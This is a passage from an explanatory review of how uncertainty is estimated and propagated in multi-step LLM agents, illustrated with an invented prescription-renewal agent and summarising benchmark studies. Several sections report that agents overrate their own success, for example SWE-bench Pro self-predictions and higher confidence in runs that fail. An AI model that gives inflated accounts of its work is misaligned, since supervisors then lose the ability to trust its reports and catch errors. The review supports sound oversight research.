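Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all the earlier steps were right, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and step k being right. The last factor is 1/3 when Rₖ₋₁ is 0.90 and 4/3 when it is 0.36, which is about the chance that 20 independent steps are all right if each has a 95% chance of being right. The same correlation therefore matters four times as much late in the run as near the start.

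### Errors that cancel

An agent's errors at different steps are usually positively dependent, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. Errors therefore cluster in the same runs, and more runs have no errors than independence would predict. This dependence makes the product of the steps' success probabilities too low an estimate of the chance of an error-free run, while overconfidence at each step makes it too high.

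The two errors can partly cancel, as in this invented example. An agent takes 20 steps on each patient's chart. Half of a clinic's patients have tidy charts, on which each step is right 99% of the time, and half have messy charts, on which each step is right 91% of the time. Within each group, the steps are independent. Runs succeed 82% of the time on tidy charts and 15% on messy ones, so overall success is about 48%. The average step is right 95% of the time, and multiplying that across 20 steps gives an estimate of 36%. If the agent states 97% confidence at every step, the product is 54%, only six points too high. Correcting its stated confidence to 95% would make the estimate for the run worse, because 36% is 12 points too low.

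The agent would do much better if its confidence depended on the chart. If it stated 99% confidence per step on tidy charts and 91% on messy ones, the products would be 82% and 15%, and both would be right. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest estimating, at each step, the chance of a first error given the history so far. It is hard to find enough data for late steps, however. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being correct, only about 77 of 1,000 runs would get through 50 steps without an error.

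Lin and colleagues also looked for both effects in real runs. On short chains of linked questions, overconfidence dominated and the product was too high. Evidence of dependence was weak there, with a small positive correlation in one of four conditions. Dependence was clearer in runs of up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Beyond the first few steps, the product of the average accuracies at each step was too low for both models tested. A clinic can't assume that either effect is negligible, and would need labelled runs of its own agent to find out which is larger.

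### Retries

All of these products assume that one wrong step ruins the run, which isn't true of agents that can retry or replan. Suppose a query to the interaction database fails 10% of the time and the agent retries it once. If the failures are independent, the agent gets its answer 99% of the time. A product that counts the failed query as a wrong step would lower the confidence in the run far too much. The same happens when the agent opens the wrong record and then corrects itself.

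One fix is to redefine a correct step as one after which the run can still succeed. Opening the wrong record would then count as correct if the agent could still recover, and the run would succeed exactly when every step was correct. But Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can observe this label during the run. The new definition makes the formula valid again but doesn't make the estimate any easier, because whether the run can still succeed is close to what the clinician wanted to know.

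### Averages, minimums and weights

Developers often use simpler summaries than the product. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compares three: the confidence at the last step, the lowest confidence in the run, and the average. The table shows these and the product for two invented runs of 20 steps. In run A, the agent is 97% confident at every step. Run B is the same except at one step, where the agent is only 50% confident that it has identified the right patient.

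| Summary | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 54% | 28% |
| Lowest confidence | 97% | 50% |
| Average | 97% | 95% |
| Last step | 97% | 97% |

Averaging confidence across the steps almost hides the doubt about the patient's identity, and using only the last step's confidence hides it completely. Using the lowest confidence reveals the doubt but ignores the number of steps, so a run of 200 steps at 97% each would look as safe as a single step at 97%.

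Another option is to add the step uncertainties, which is equivalent to multiplying the step probabilities when each uncertainty is a negative log-probability. Oh and colleagues include the uncertainty in the original request and in responses from tools and users, as well as in the agent's own actions. They object that earlier methods ignore how interaction can reduce uncertainty. A sum of positive terms can only grow during a run, so if the patient writes back to say which blood pressure tablets she means, the sum still includes the doubt her reply removed.

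Some steps matter more than others, so *SAUP* (situation awareness uncertainty propagation; Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) weights each step by how far the agent seems to have strayed.

1. Score the uncertainty U of each step. They use token probabilities, but any single-step estimator would do.
2. Use a small language model to measure how far the run has moved from the original question, and how far each observation is from the action that produced it.
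3. Convert these distances into a weight W for the step.
4. Combine the N steps as √((1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²).

For the third step, they can add the two distances or use a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unobserved states from observed signals. Here the signals are the distances, and the states are a correct path, a moderate deviation and a large one.

Suppose the renewal agent's uncertainty is 0.5 when it identifies the patient and 0.1 at each of the other four steps. With equal weights of 1, the combined score is 0.24. This is above the plain average of 0.18 because squaring emphasises large values. Doubling the weight on the patient's identity raises the score to 0.46, and halving it lowers the score to 0.14. None of these numbers is a probability, so the clinic would need data from past runs to convert them.

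The hidden Markov model needs examples of steps that someone has labelled as on or off the correct path, and labelling is slow. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, object that these labels have to come from the same kind of task as the one being judged. The distances may also miss the error the clinic fears. The chart of another patient with the same name is about as relevant to a request for blood pressure tablets as the right chart, so the text gives no reason to increase the weight.

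### Uncertainty inherited from earlier choices

Duan and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that a step can look certain only because the agent has already made an uncertain choice. They divide the uncertainty of each step into an intrinsic part, which remains when all the earlier choices are fixed, and an extrinsic part, which the step inherits from those choices. For the second of two steps,

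H(y₂) = H(y₂ | y₁) + I(y₂; y₁),

where H is entropy and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one choice reveals about the other.

Suppose the renewal agent is equally likely to open either of two charts, and it always prescribes 10 mg with chart A open and 20 mg with chart B open. If the clinic samples the dose ten times with chart A open, it gets 10 mg every time, so the intrinsic uncertainty is zero. But before the agent chose a chart, the two doses were equally likely. The total uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and all of it is inherited from the choice of chart, so any method that measures uncertainty only at the dose step would miss it.

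Measuring the inherited part directly would require trying every possible earlier choice and seeing where it leads. Ten options at each of five steps make 100,000 possible paths. UProp instead follows one path at a time. It samples several actions at a step, picks one at random, weighted by probability, carries it out, and samples again at the next step. With ten samples per step, a five-step run needs 50 sampled actions.

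This saves a lot of computing, but UProp has no data on what would have happened after the actions it didn't pick. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the other samples at earlier steps differed from the one it followed. If they were all the same, the inherited uncertainty is small. The approximation assumes that similar earlier choices lead to similar later ones. This may be reasonable for two search queries with slightly different wording. It is less reasonable for patient numbers 4471 and 4417, which look almost identical as text but open unrelated charts.

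Each step can inherit uncertainty from every earlier one, so longer runs have higher total uncertainty. In UProp, Duan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by a factor that grows with the number of steps and with the ratio of inherited to intrinsic uncertainty. They also assume that the environment always responds the same way to the same choices, which isn't true of a database that sometimes times out. UProp averages over several complete runs to get a better estimate. A clinic would have to carry out these runs in a copy of its records system, because otherwise each one could issue a real prescription.

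The result still measures variation in the agent's choices, so, like repeated sampling of a single step, it misses mistakes the agent makes consistently. An agent that could reach the right dose by several good routes may also appear more uncertain than it should.

### Locating the faulty stage

A supervisor who learns that a run is doubtful also needs to know where to look, and a Bayesian network can help. It is a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of its causes.

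Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, built a Bayesian network for a system that answers questions using documents it retrieves. A planner decides what to look up, an evaluator judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator writes the answer. For the planner and evaluator, they estimate uncertainty by sampling new outputs and measuring how far they are from the original. For the generator, they use P(True), the variant of stated confidence described earlier. Overall success, the final event in the network, requires all three stages to succeed.

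The same approach could cover three parts of a renewal. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 10% in identifying the patient, 20% in the interaction check and 5% in the dose, independently of each other. The run succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%, and fails with probability 32%. If a clinician then finds that the renewal was wrong, Bayes' rule gives the chance that each part was at fault:

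- patient identification: 0.10 / 0.316, or about 32%,
- interaction check: 0.20 / 0.316, or about 63%,
- dose: 0.05 / 0.316, or about 16%.

These percentages add up to more than 100% because more than one part can be wrong. The clinician should start with the interaction check. If it is correct, the other two parts become more likely to be wrong.

However, if there are no arrows between the stages, the network's estimate of overall success is still the product of the stages' probabilities of success, with the same weaknesses. A table that makes the dose depend on the chart would be more realistic, but someone would have to estimate its probabilities from past runs. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that their all-or-nothing rule explains why the network overestimated the risk of failure on one of their two sets of questions. The rule also treats every stage's signal equally, even one that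 is barely better than chance. The researchers report how well the network predicts wrong answers, but not how well it identifies the stage where the error occurred.

Networks of this kind can at least show how uncertainty compounds. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives an actuarial example with an overall certainty of 55%, well below that of any individual agent. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. When the evaluator in Donaldson and colleagues' system sends the planner back for more evidence, the network uses only the cycle that the evaluator finally accepts. An answer that took five attempts can therefore look the same as one that took one.

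*DenoiseFlow* (2026) repairs a failed run using a map of which steps depend on which. After a check confirms a failure, the system traces influence backwards to find the most likely root cause, sets the uncertainty at that step to its maximum, and restarts the run from there. This would help if a check caught a wrong dose before step 5, but it can't undo a prescription that a pharmacy has already dispensed or fix an error that no check detects.

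### Learning from whole runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, avoid choosing a rule for combining steps. Their method, holistic trajectory calibration (HTC), learns from past runs which patterns tend to come before a failure. It starts with the probability of every token the agent wrote and condenses these into 48 numbers about the run, which fall into four groups:

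- how confidence changes from one step to the next,
- how much it varies within a step,
- what it looks like at the start and at the end,
- how long the run is, in steps and in tokens.

HTC then turns these features of a run into a probability with the same calculation that the simplest probe applies to a hidden state. One version uses all 48 features, and another drops those that contribute little.

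HTC's labels are easier to obtain than SAUP's because they record only whether each run succeeded. HTC also doesn't assume that steps are independent or that one mistake makes the whole run fail. If agents often recover after a sudden drop in confidence, the learned weights can reflect this. HTC uses a small model because complete runs are expensive to collect and label, and a larger model could more easily memorise a few hundred examples. Zhang, Xiong and Wu prove that, with ideal use of the data, predictions based on the whole run can't be worse than those based on the last step alone, but this guarantee doesn't hold when data is limited.

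A clinic that uses a closed model may not be able to get the token probabilities that HTC needs. HTC can also learn associations that later stop holding. Suppose long runs failed more often because they involved complicated patients. If the clinic then makes the agent check each chart twice, every run gets longer, and HTC could report lower confidence even though the agent has become safer. HTC would need new labelled runs after a change like that.

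### A Markov chain of execution states

Retries are easiest to model with a Markov chain, which describes a run as a series of moves between a few states. The chance of each move depends only on the current state. Two of the states, success and failure, end the run.

In the simplest invented version, the agent is either on track or off track:

| From | To on track | To off track | To success | To failure |
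|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Off track | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

Let a be the chance of eventual success from on track and b the chance from off track. After one more step, the agent has either finished or is in one of the two states again, so

a = 0.10 + 0.80a + 0.10b,

b = 0.30a + 0.50b.

The second equation gives b = 0.6a. Substituting this into the first gives 0.14a = 0.10, so a is about 0.71 and b about 0.43. An agent that has gone off track therefore still has a 43% chance of success, whereas multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct assigns that run no chance of success.

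For any number of states, r = (I − Q)⁻¹b lists the chances of eventual success. Q contains the chances of moving between unfinished states, I is the identity matrix, and b now lists the chances of succeeding in the next step. The inverse matrix also gives the average time spent in each state. Here a run that starts on track lasts about 8.6 steps on average. If the clinic stops the agent after ten steps, the chance of success is only about 53%, because many runs that would have succeeded are still unfinished.

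A developer can use the chain to compare improvements before building them. If the chance of going off track falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the chance of staying on track rises by the same amount, the chance of eventual success rises from 71% to 83%. Improving recovery instead, so that the chance of getting back on track rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and the chance of failure falls from 0.20 to 0.10, also raises the chance of eventual success to 83%.

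Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fit such chains to logs of ag

 runs. Their software describes each step by features such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the step is a retry. It groups similar steps into states and counts how often one state follows another. It adds one to every count so that a move missing from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero. It also calculates how uncertain each estimated probability is.

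Two tests then check whether the chain is a reasonable description. One compares the predicted and actual number of steps in successful runs. The other checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions. Both tests are necessary. When Tran-Truong and Le simulated 15 sets of runs in which the previous state mattered, the timing test accepted every set and the other test rejected every set. They used only simulated runs for validation and left raw runs from two common agent benchmarks to future work. The results show that the software can recover a chain when there is one, but they don't show that real agents behave like one.

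In the worked example, an agent that has been off track for ten steps is as likely to recover as one that has just gone astray, but a real agent with a misleading history may become less likely to recover as it builds on the mistake. The states also have to be visible in the log. The log records retries and tool calls, but not that an agent is working from the wrong patient's chart, so that agent would look on track. The 71% is an average over past runs that were in the same state, which makes it more useful to a developer choosing between designs than to a clinician deciding about one patient.

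### How doubt disappears between components

All of these methods need the uncertainty from earlier steps, which is often unavailable. Suppose a separate component identifies patients for the renewal agent. It finds two people with the same name, assigns them probabilities of 52% and 48%, and returns only the more likely match, "patient 4471". It would have returned the same ID if the probability had been 99%. The renewal agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it reads patient 4471's chart and chooses a sensible dose for that chart, even though the chart may belong to the wrong patient.

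Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this confidence laundering. Software components usually pass on finished outputs, such as a query, a record number or a completed form. The next component needs a definite input, so the alternatives and the reasons for doubt are left out. A valid format can also make a weak decision look as if someone had checked it. The next component may detect a problem later, for example if the chart doesn't mention blood pressure tablets, but it would have to estimate the risk afresh from the remaining evidence, with no record that there was a second candidate.

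The simplest remedy is to send a confidence number with the result, such as "patient 4471, confidence 52%". Shi and colleagues found that adding an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in the next component for every model they tested. A number adds little overhead, and ordinary software can act on it, but it doesn't show what the doubt is about or what would resolve it. The 52% concerns the patient's identity, but a later component could read it as confidence in the dose. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a signal's meaning can shift like this as it moves through a system, and proposes recording what each signal refers to, what it is for, whose uncertainty it expresses and who will use it.

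Another remedy is to pass the reason for the uncertainty on to later steps in words. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues have an agent write down its confidence and an explanation with every action, and keep both in its memory. An entry might read "52%, two patients share this name and I have not compared dates of birth". The agent doesn't have to act on the note, but the note is in the text the model uses to generate its next action, so it can make the agent more likely to look for information. In a fuller version, the agent reconsiders when its confidence is below a threshold. Prompted with its own explanation, it generates three alternatives and favours actions that come up often and with high confidence. If the result is still doubtful, it rereads the whole history and tries again.

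In ALFWorld, keeping these notes reduced the calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.31 to 0.11. The Brier score improved less, from 0.26 to 0.22. These tests used a single agent that read its own notes, which is easier than passing them to a different component that may ignore or interpret them differently. The notes also rely on the model's stated confidence and explanations, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

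Shi and colleagues prefer to pass on part of the model's internal state, because a number or a sentence leaves out much of what the state contains. The receiving model could get a few extra vectors with its input, or some of the sender's internal activations directly. Shi and colleagues report that this helps the next component recover from upstream uncertainty better than numbers or text do. But it requires access to the internals of both models and a way to make the sender's state usable by the receiver. Clinics that buy models as online services would rarely have either. Neither a clinician nor anyone investigating a wrong prescription afterwards could read such a signal.

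For a supervised renewal, a readable record seems the better choice, even if it loses some information. It could list the chosen patient, the other candidate, the confidence in each and the check that would distinguish them. The renewal agent could then compare dates of birth before opening a chart, and the clinician could see whether it had done so. The record doesn't help if the identifying component assigned full confidence to the wrong patient, because then there is no uncertainty to report. When there is uncertainty, every handoff has to preserve it until it reaches the clinician, because, as Xia and colleagues note, human oversight cannot restore a signal already lost between two components.

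## How well current estimates predict an agent's failures

A confidence score for a whole run helps the clinician only if failed runs tend to get lower scores than successful ones. Researchers test this on benchmarks, sets of tasks with outcomes that software can check. In τ²-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company. It talks to a customer simulated by another language model and uses tools to read and change records. As in a prescription renewal, someone makes an incomplete request, and the agent has to look things up, ask questions and then commit a change.

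Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks. They estimated uncertainty from negative log-likelihood, token entropy and stated confidence, averaging each over the run. The last three columns show how well each estimate separated successes from failures (AUROC).

| Model and domain | Runs that succeeded | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
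| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The best result, 0.69, is modest, and the worst, 0.47, is slightly below chance. The correlation between estimate and outcome was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom. Kimi's telecom scores look respectable, but they may rest on only four failures, since its success rate matches 110 successes in 114 tasks.

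Oh and colleagues also tracked how average uncertainty changed during the runs. In telecom, it fell more steeply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so a supervisor watching it would have been falsely reassured.

### Agreement among complete runs

Bouchard and Chauhan published a broader and somewhat more encouraging comparison in August 2026. They tested five models (GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) on 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, plus 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a benchmark for calling software functions. For each task they recorded one main run and three extra runs with more randomness, then used various scores to predict whether the main run succeeded.

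The table groups the scores by type. For each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, Bouchard and Chauhan took the best score of each type, then averaged these best scores.

| Type of score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-assessment | One more model call | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on actions | Three more runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
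| Agreement on the final message | Three more runs and a small language model | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | Three more runs and three model calls | 0.69 | 0.87 |

These averages favour types with many variants, because the best variant was picked after seeing the results, and a larger set is more likely to include one that scored well by chance. Agreement on actions had four variants and judged agreement had only one, so the 0.02 difference between them means little. Token probabilities averaged only 0.63, even with a dozen variants in the main comparison.

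The AUROC of token scores depended heavily on how Bouchard and Chauhan combined the turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, averaging the probability of each action over the run gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using the first action alone gave 0.23. The same rule could also work in one domain and fail in another. With GPT-4o-mini, the lowest length-adjusted probability in the run scored 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. Of 240 token-based results, 91 were below 0.5, although only 21 were low enough to rule out chance. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried weighting the steps in ways inspired by SAUP, described in the previous section, and these versions averaged about 0.43 on τ²-bench. They lacked the labels and separate reasoning text that SAUP uses, so their scores aren't a fair test of the original method.

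Self-assessment was the strongest low-compute method in most settings. P(True), a self-assessment method, scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on BFCL-v4 for all five models, but ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 each completed 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) scored 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3, so a capable agent isn't necessarily good at judging its own work.

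Agreement among runs was often the strongest signal where self-assessment was weak. On airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the difference was clearly more than noise only for Qwen3.5-9B. Judged agreement reached 0.87 there but fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where only 11% of runs succeeded. With so few successes, most comparisons were between two failed runs, and runs that fail in the same way agree with each other.

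All these figures have wide margins of error. The typical 95% interval was about 0.10 either side of the estimate in the 12 combinations with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and 0.17 in the other eight. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore put more weight on patterns across combinations than on the winner in any one.

Bouchard and Chauhan's results look better than those of Oh and colleagues mostly because the two studies tested different things. Oh and colleagues did not resample runs, and they averaged every estimate over the turns. Averaging also did badly in Bouchard and Chauhan's study, where average token probabilities were at or below chance on airline tasks for every model. Bouchard and Chauhan had the model assess the transcript once, up to its final action, and included BFCL-v4, where self-assessment worked best. Both studies found weak and inconsistent results for token scores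 on retail and telecom tasks, where they overlap most closely.

Resampling would also be harder for a clinic than for a benchmark, because a patient won't answer the agent's questions four times as a simulated customer will. The clinic would need a simulated patient as well as a copy of its records. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action on airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59. Resampling complete runs gave up to 0.65 for the same model and tasks, but with only 12 successes the difference could be due to chance.

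### Agents' predictions of their own success

Besides ranking runs badly, confidence estimates can be far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found this for three of the most capable models at the time in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where agents must fix or extend real software, typically by changing about 100 lines across four files. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the probability of success.

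They asked for this estimate before the agent started work, at three points while it worked, and after it finished. At the end they used two instructions, one to review the change and one to look for bugs in it.

| When the model made its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
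| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The average estimate was too high in every case except Claude's at the three-quarter point. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of predictions for successful tasks put it below 30%. A clinic that accepted changes whenever the agent was at least 70% confident would therefore have accepted most of the failures.

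Confidence fell during the work by similar amounts whether the task ended in success or failure. For Claude, it fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A supervisor who stopped runs because confidence was dropping would have stopped runs that would have succeeded as well as runs that would have failed.

Reviewing the finished work didn't clearly improve the estimates either. The AUROC was 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the work, in the order of the table, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after an ordinary review. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change leads the reviewing model to give less weight to the task's difficulty. In one case, the estimate before the work was 45% because the task required an exact setting name that the agent couldn't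 look up. The reviewing model raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

Asking for bugs brought the estimates closer to the truth. One patch added a field to a list of data to fetch, and the ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting review gave it 25%, because another part of the program would still leave the field out of the result. This patch also failed. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, bug hunting lowered confidence by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, which improves calibration without helping to distinguish successes from failures. Fitting a simple curve to the ordinary reviews would have improved calibration more, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 instead of 0.30. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the failures, so bug hunting may have added information, but again the gains in AUROC were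 not statistically significant. Bug hunting also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they are all overconfident. Before work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Calibration during a run

Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates at only three points during the work, but a supervisor may look at a run at any time. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which works like ordinary ECE except that each run contributes several estimates.

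1. Choose checkpoints in each run, such as every step, by a rule that doesn't depend on the confidence scores.
2. At each checkpoint, record the agent's confidence that the run will succeed.
3. Pair every one of those figures with the final outcome of the run.
4. Calculate the ECE over all the pairs, again sorting them into bins by confidence.

In symbols, TC-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) |ȳₘ − r̄ₘ|, where n is the total number of pairs, nₘ is the number in bin m, ȳₘ is their share of successes, and r̄ₘ is their average confidence.

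Pooling all the steps can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always states 60% confidence, and 70 of its 100 runs succeed. Fifty runs succeed before step 10, and 20 of the 50 still going at step 10 eventually succeed. Checkpoints at steps 1 and 10 give 150 pairs of confidence and outcome, and 90 of them (70 + 20) come from successful runs. That is 60%, which matches the stated confidence, so the checkpoint calibration error is zero. Yet the agent was 10 points underconfident at step 1 and 20 points overconfident at step 10. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each stage, which is average confidence minus the success rate.

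They tested this on two kinds of task. In HotpotQA, an agent has up to six steps to search for documents and answer a question, and they used 300 questions. In ALFWorld, the text-based game of household tasks, the agent has up to 50 steps, and they analysed 512 runs with Qwen3.5-9B and 416 with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | Checkpoint calibration error | Early gap | Late gap |
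|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.13 | −10 points | +29 points |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 0.25 | +25 points | +61 points |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.21 | −12 points | +42 points |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.65 | +30 points | +83 points |

For ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten steps and "late" the last ten. All four combinations were overconfident late in the run, when a supervisor has the least time left to act. The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 checkpoints, so its size is very uncertain. Applying the same confidence correction at every step doesn't fix the late overconfidence. For Qwen2.5-32B, it cut the checkpoint calibration error to 0.03 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

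Lin and colleagues then compared stated confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. They fitted it to other runs to estimate how often runs still going at a given step succeed. In ALFWorld the baseline did much better, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 0.77 for Llama's, against 0.53 and 0.29 for stated confidence. Llama's 0.29 is far below chance, which means the model tended to state higher confidence at checkpoints in runs that went on to fail. On HotpotQA, Gemini's confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, though its probabilities were much less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B there was no reliable difference.

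The step number predicts failure well in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early while failing ones continue towards the step limit. It would be of limited use to someone supervising several agents, since it gives every run at step 30 the same score. An estimator can therefore score well just by tracking how long a run has lasted, so any test of a more elaborate method should include the step number as a baseline.

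ALFWorld's built-in planner also makes it possible to check individual steps, by showing whether an action moved the agent further from its goal. Although both models were overconfident about the run as a whole in its late stages, by this standard they were underconfident about their individual actions throughout.

In runs with an error, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. Average confidence in that action was about 85% for both. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to at least as good a position as before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo the mistake. A warning based on confidence would usually have missed the first error, when it could have helped most.

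### Calibrators trained on past runs

Labelled runs from the same kind of task can improve results. Holistic trajectory calibration (HTC), described in the previous section, learns from 48 features of a run and had the best published calibration in several of these settings. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it on eight benchmarks with models that included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3.1. The table gives results for the version that drops the less useful features, trained separately on each benchmark. They used the eighth benchmark, a multiple-choice exam called MMLU-Pro, to train calibrators for other tasks.

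| Benchmark | Type of task | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics problems | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.03 | 0.64 |
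| GAIA | Open-ended assistant tasks | 0.14 | 0.69 |

HTC's calibration errors are low, but its ranking is only moderately better than in the other studies. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.61. HTC cut the ECE to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only to 0.64. Most of the drop in ECE must come from learning that the agent usually fails, which doesn't help a supervisor find the runs that succeed. On SimpleQA, a one-parameter correction to the token probabilities of the last step achieved almost the same ECE as HTC (0.071 against 0.068), but HTC ranked runs better (AUROC 0.75 against 0.70).

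A calibrator can also go wrong when a clinic uses it on new work. Zhang and colleagues found that a calibrator trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself, so calibrators can carry over between similar tasks. But when they applied one trained on MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam, its AUROC stayed at about 0.64 while its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.50. It ranked runs as well as before, but its probabilities were too inaccurate for a clinic to use with a fixed threshold.

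Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on an eighth, GAIA. The general calibrator had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14), but also a lower AUROC (0.65 against 0.69). GAIA is the most relevant test for a clinic because it is the only one of the eight that they class as an agentic task. The others are mainly questions with short answers, although the agents could use tools to answer them.

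Two things make HTC's results harder to interpret. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled the runs as correct or incorrect, and its labels matched those of human experts on 90 to 95% of a sample. HTC's features also include the length of the run, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a method that uses length alone. Some of its advantage could therefore come from the tendency of long runs to fail more often. Lin and colleagues did not test HTC, so nobody has yet compared it with their step-number baseline.

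### What outcome labels leave out

Nearly all of these results use one label per run, success or failure. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that assess every turn. Labelling every turn takes a lot of work, because a run can exceed a hundred steps and a person may need hours to understand the rules of a task.

Final labels are enough to compute some measures, such as checkpoint calibration error, which compares each estimate with the eventual outcome. But they don't show whether a warning came at the step where the agent went wrong. Suppose two renewals fail, one because the agent opened the wrong chart at step 1 and the other because it chose the wrong dose at step 4. If confidence drops at step 4 in both, a benchmark with only final labels counts the two warnings as equally good. Yet in the first renewal, the warning came three steps late and would lead the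 clinician to check a dose that was right for the open chart.

Final labels also can't show whether the agent's confidence in each action was calibrated. They don't show whether it was uncertain because it lacked knowledge or because several actions were acceptable. If an agent doubts a wrong action, then notices the mistake and recovers, its justified doubt is scored as an error because the run succeeded. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also cause a failure by giving the wrong information, and the label doesn't distinguish this from a mistake by the agent.

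Labeling steps also requires defining a correct step. Lin and colleagues tried three definitions in ALFWorld. Under the most lenient, 96% of Llama's steps counted as correct, which left too few errors to measure reliably how errors at different steps are related.

### Results from older models

Newer models have replaced most of those tested in these studies, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 (Oh and colleagues), GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B (Bouchard and Chauhan), and the GPT and DeepSeek models behind HTC's results. The three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were current in February 2026, but their developers have since released successors. Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026, but only on questions that took it 2.7 steps on average. Their 50-step results come from small open models, so there is little direct evidence on whether the strongest agents become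 overconfident late in long runs.

The size of the overconfidence will probably go out of date sooner than the other findings. If a model always states 77% confidence and its success rate rises from 22% to 77%, it becomes calibrated without getting any better at recognising its failures. But better performance doesn't guarantee better calibration. On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of them correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but had twice the checkpoint calibration error.

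These tests are also harder to run on more reliable agents, because measuring AUROC requires enough failures to compare with the successes. Kimi-K2.5 fails on about 3.5% of telecom runs, and at that rate a clinic would need around 1,400 labelled runs to collect 50 failures.

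## Deciding when the agent should stop and ask a person

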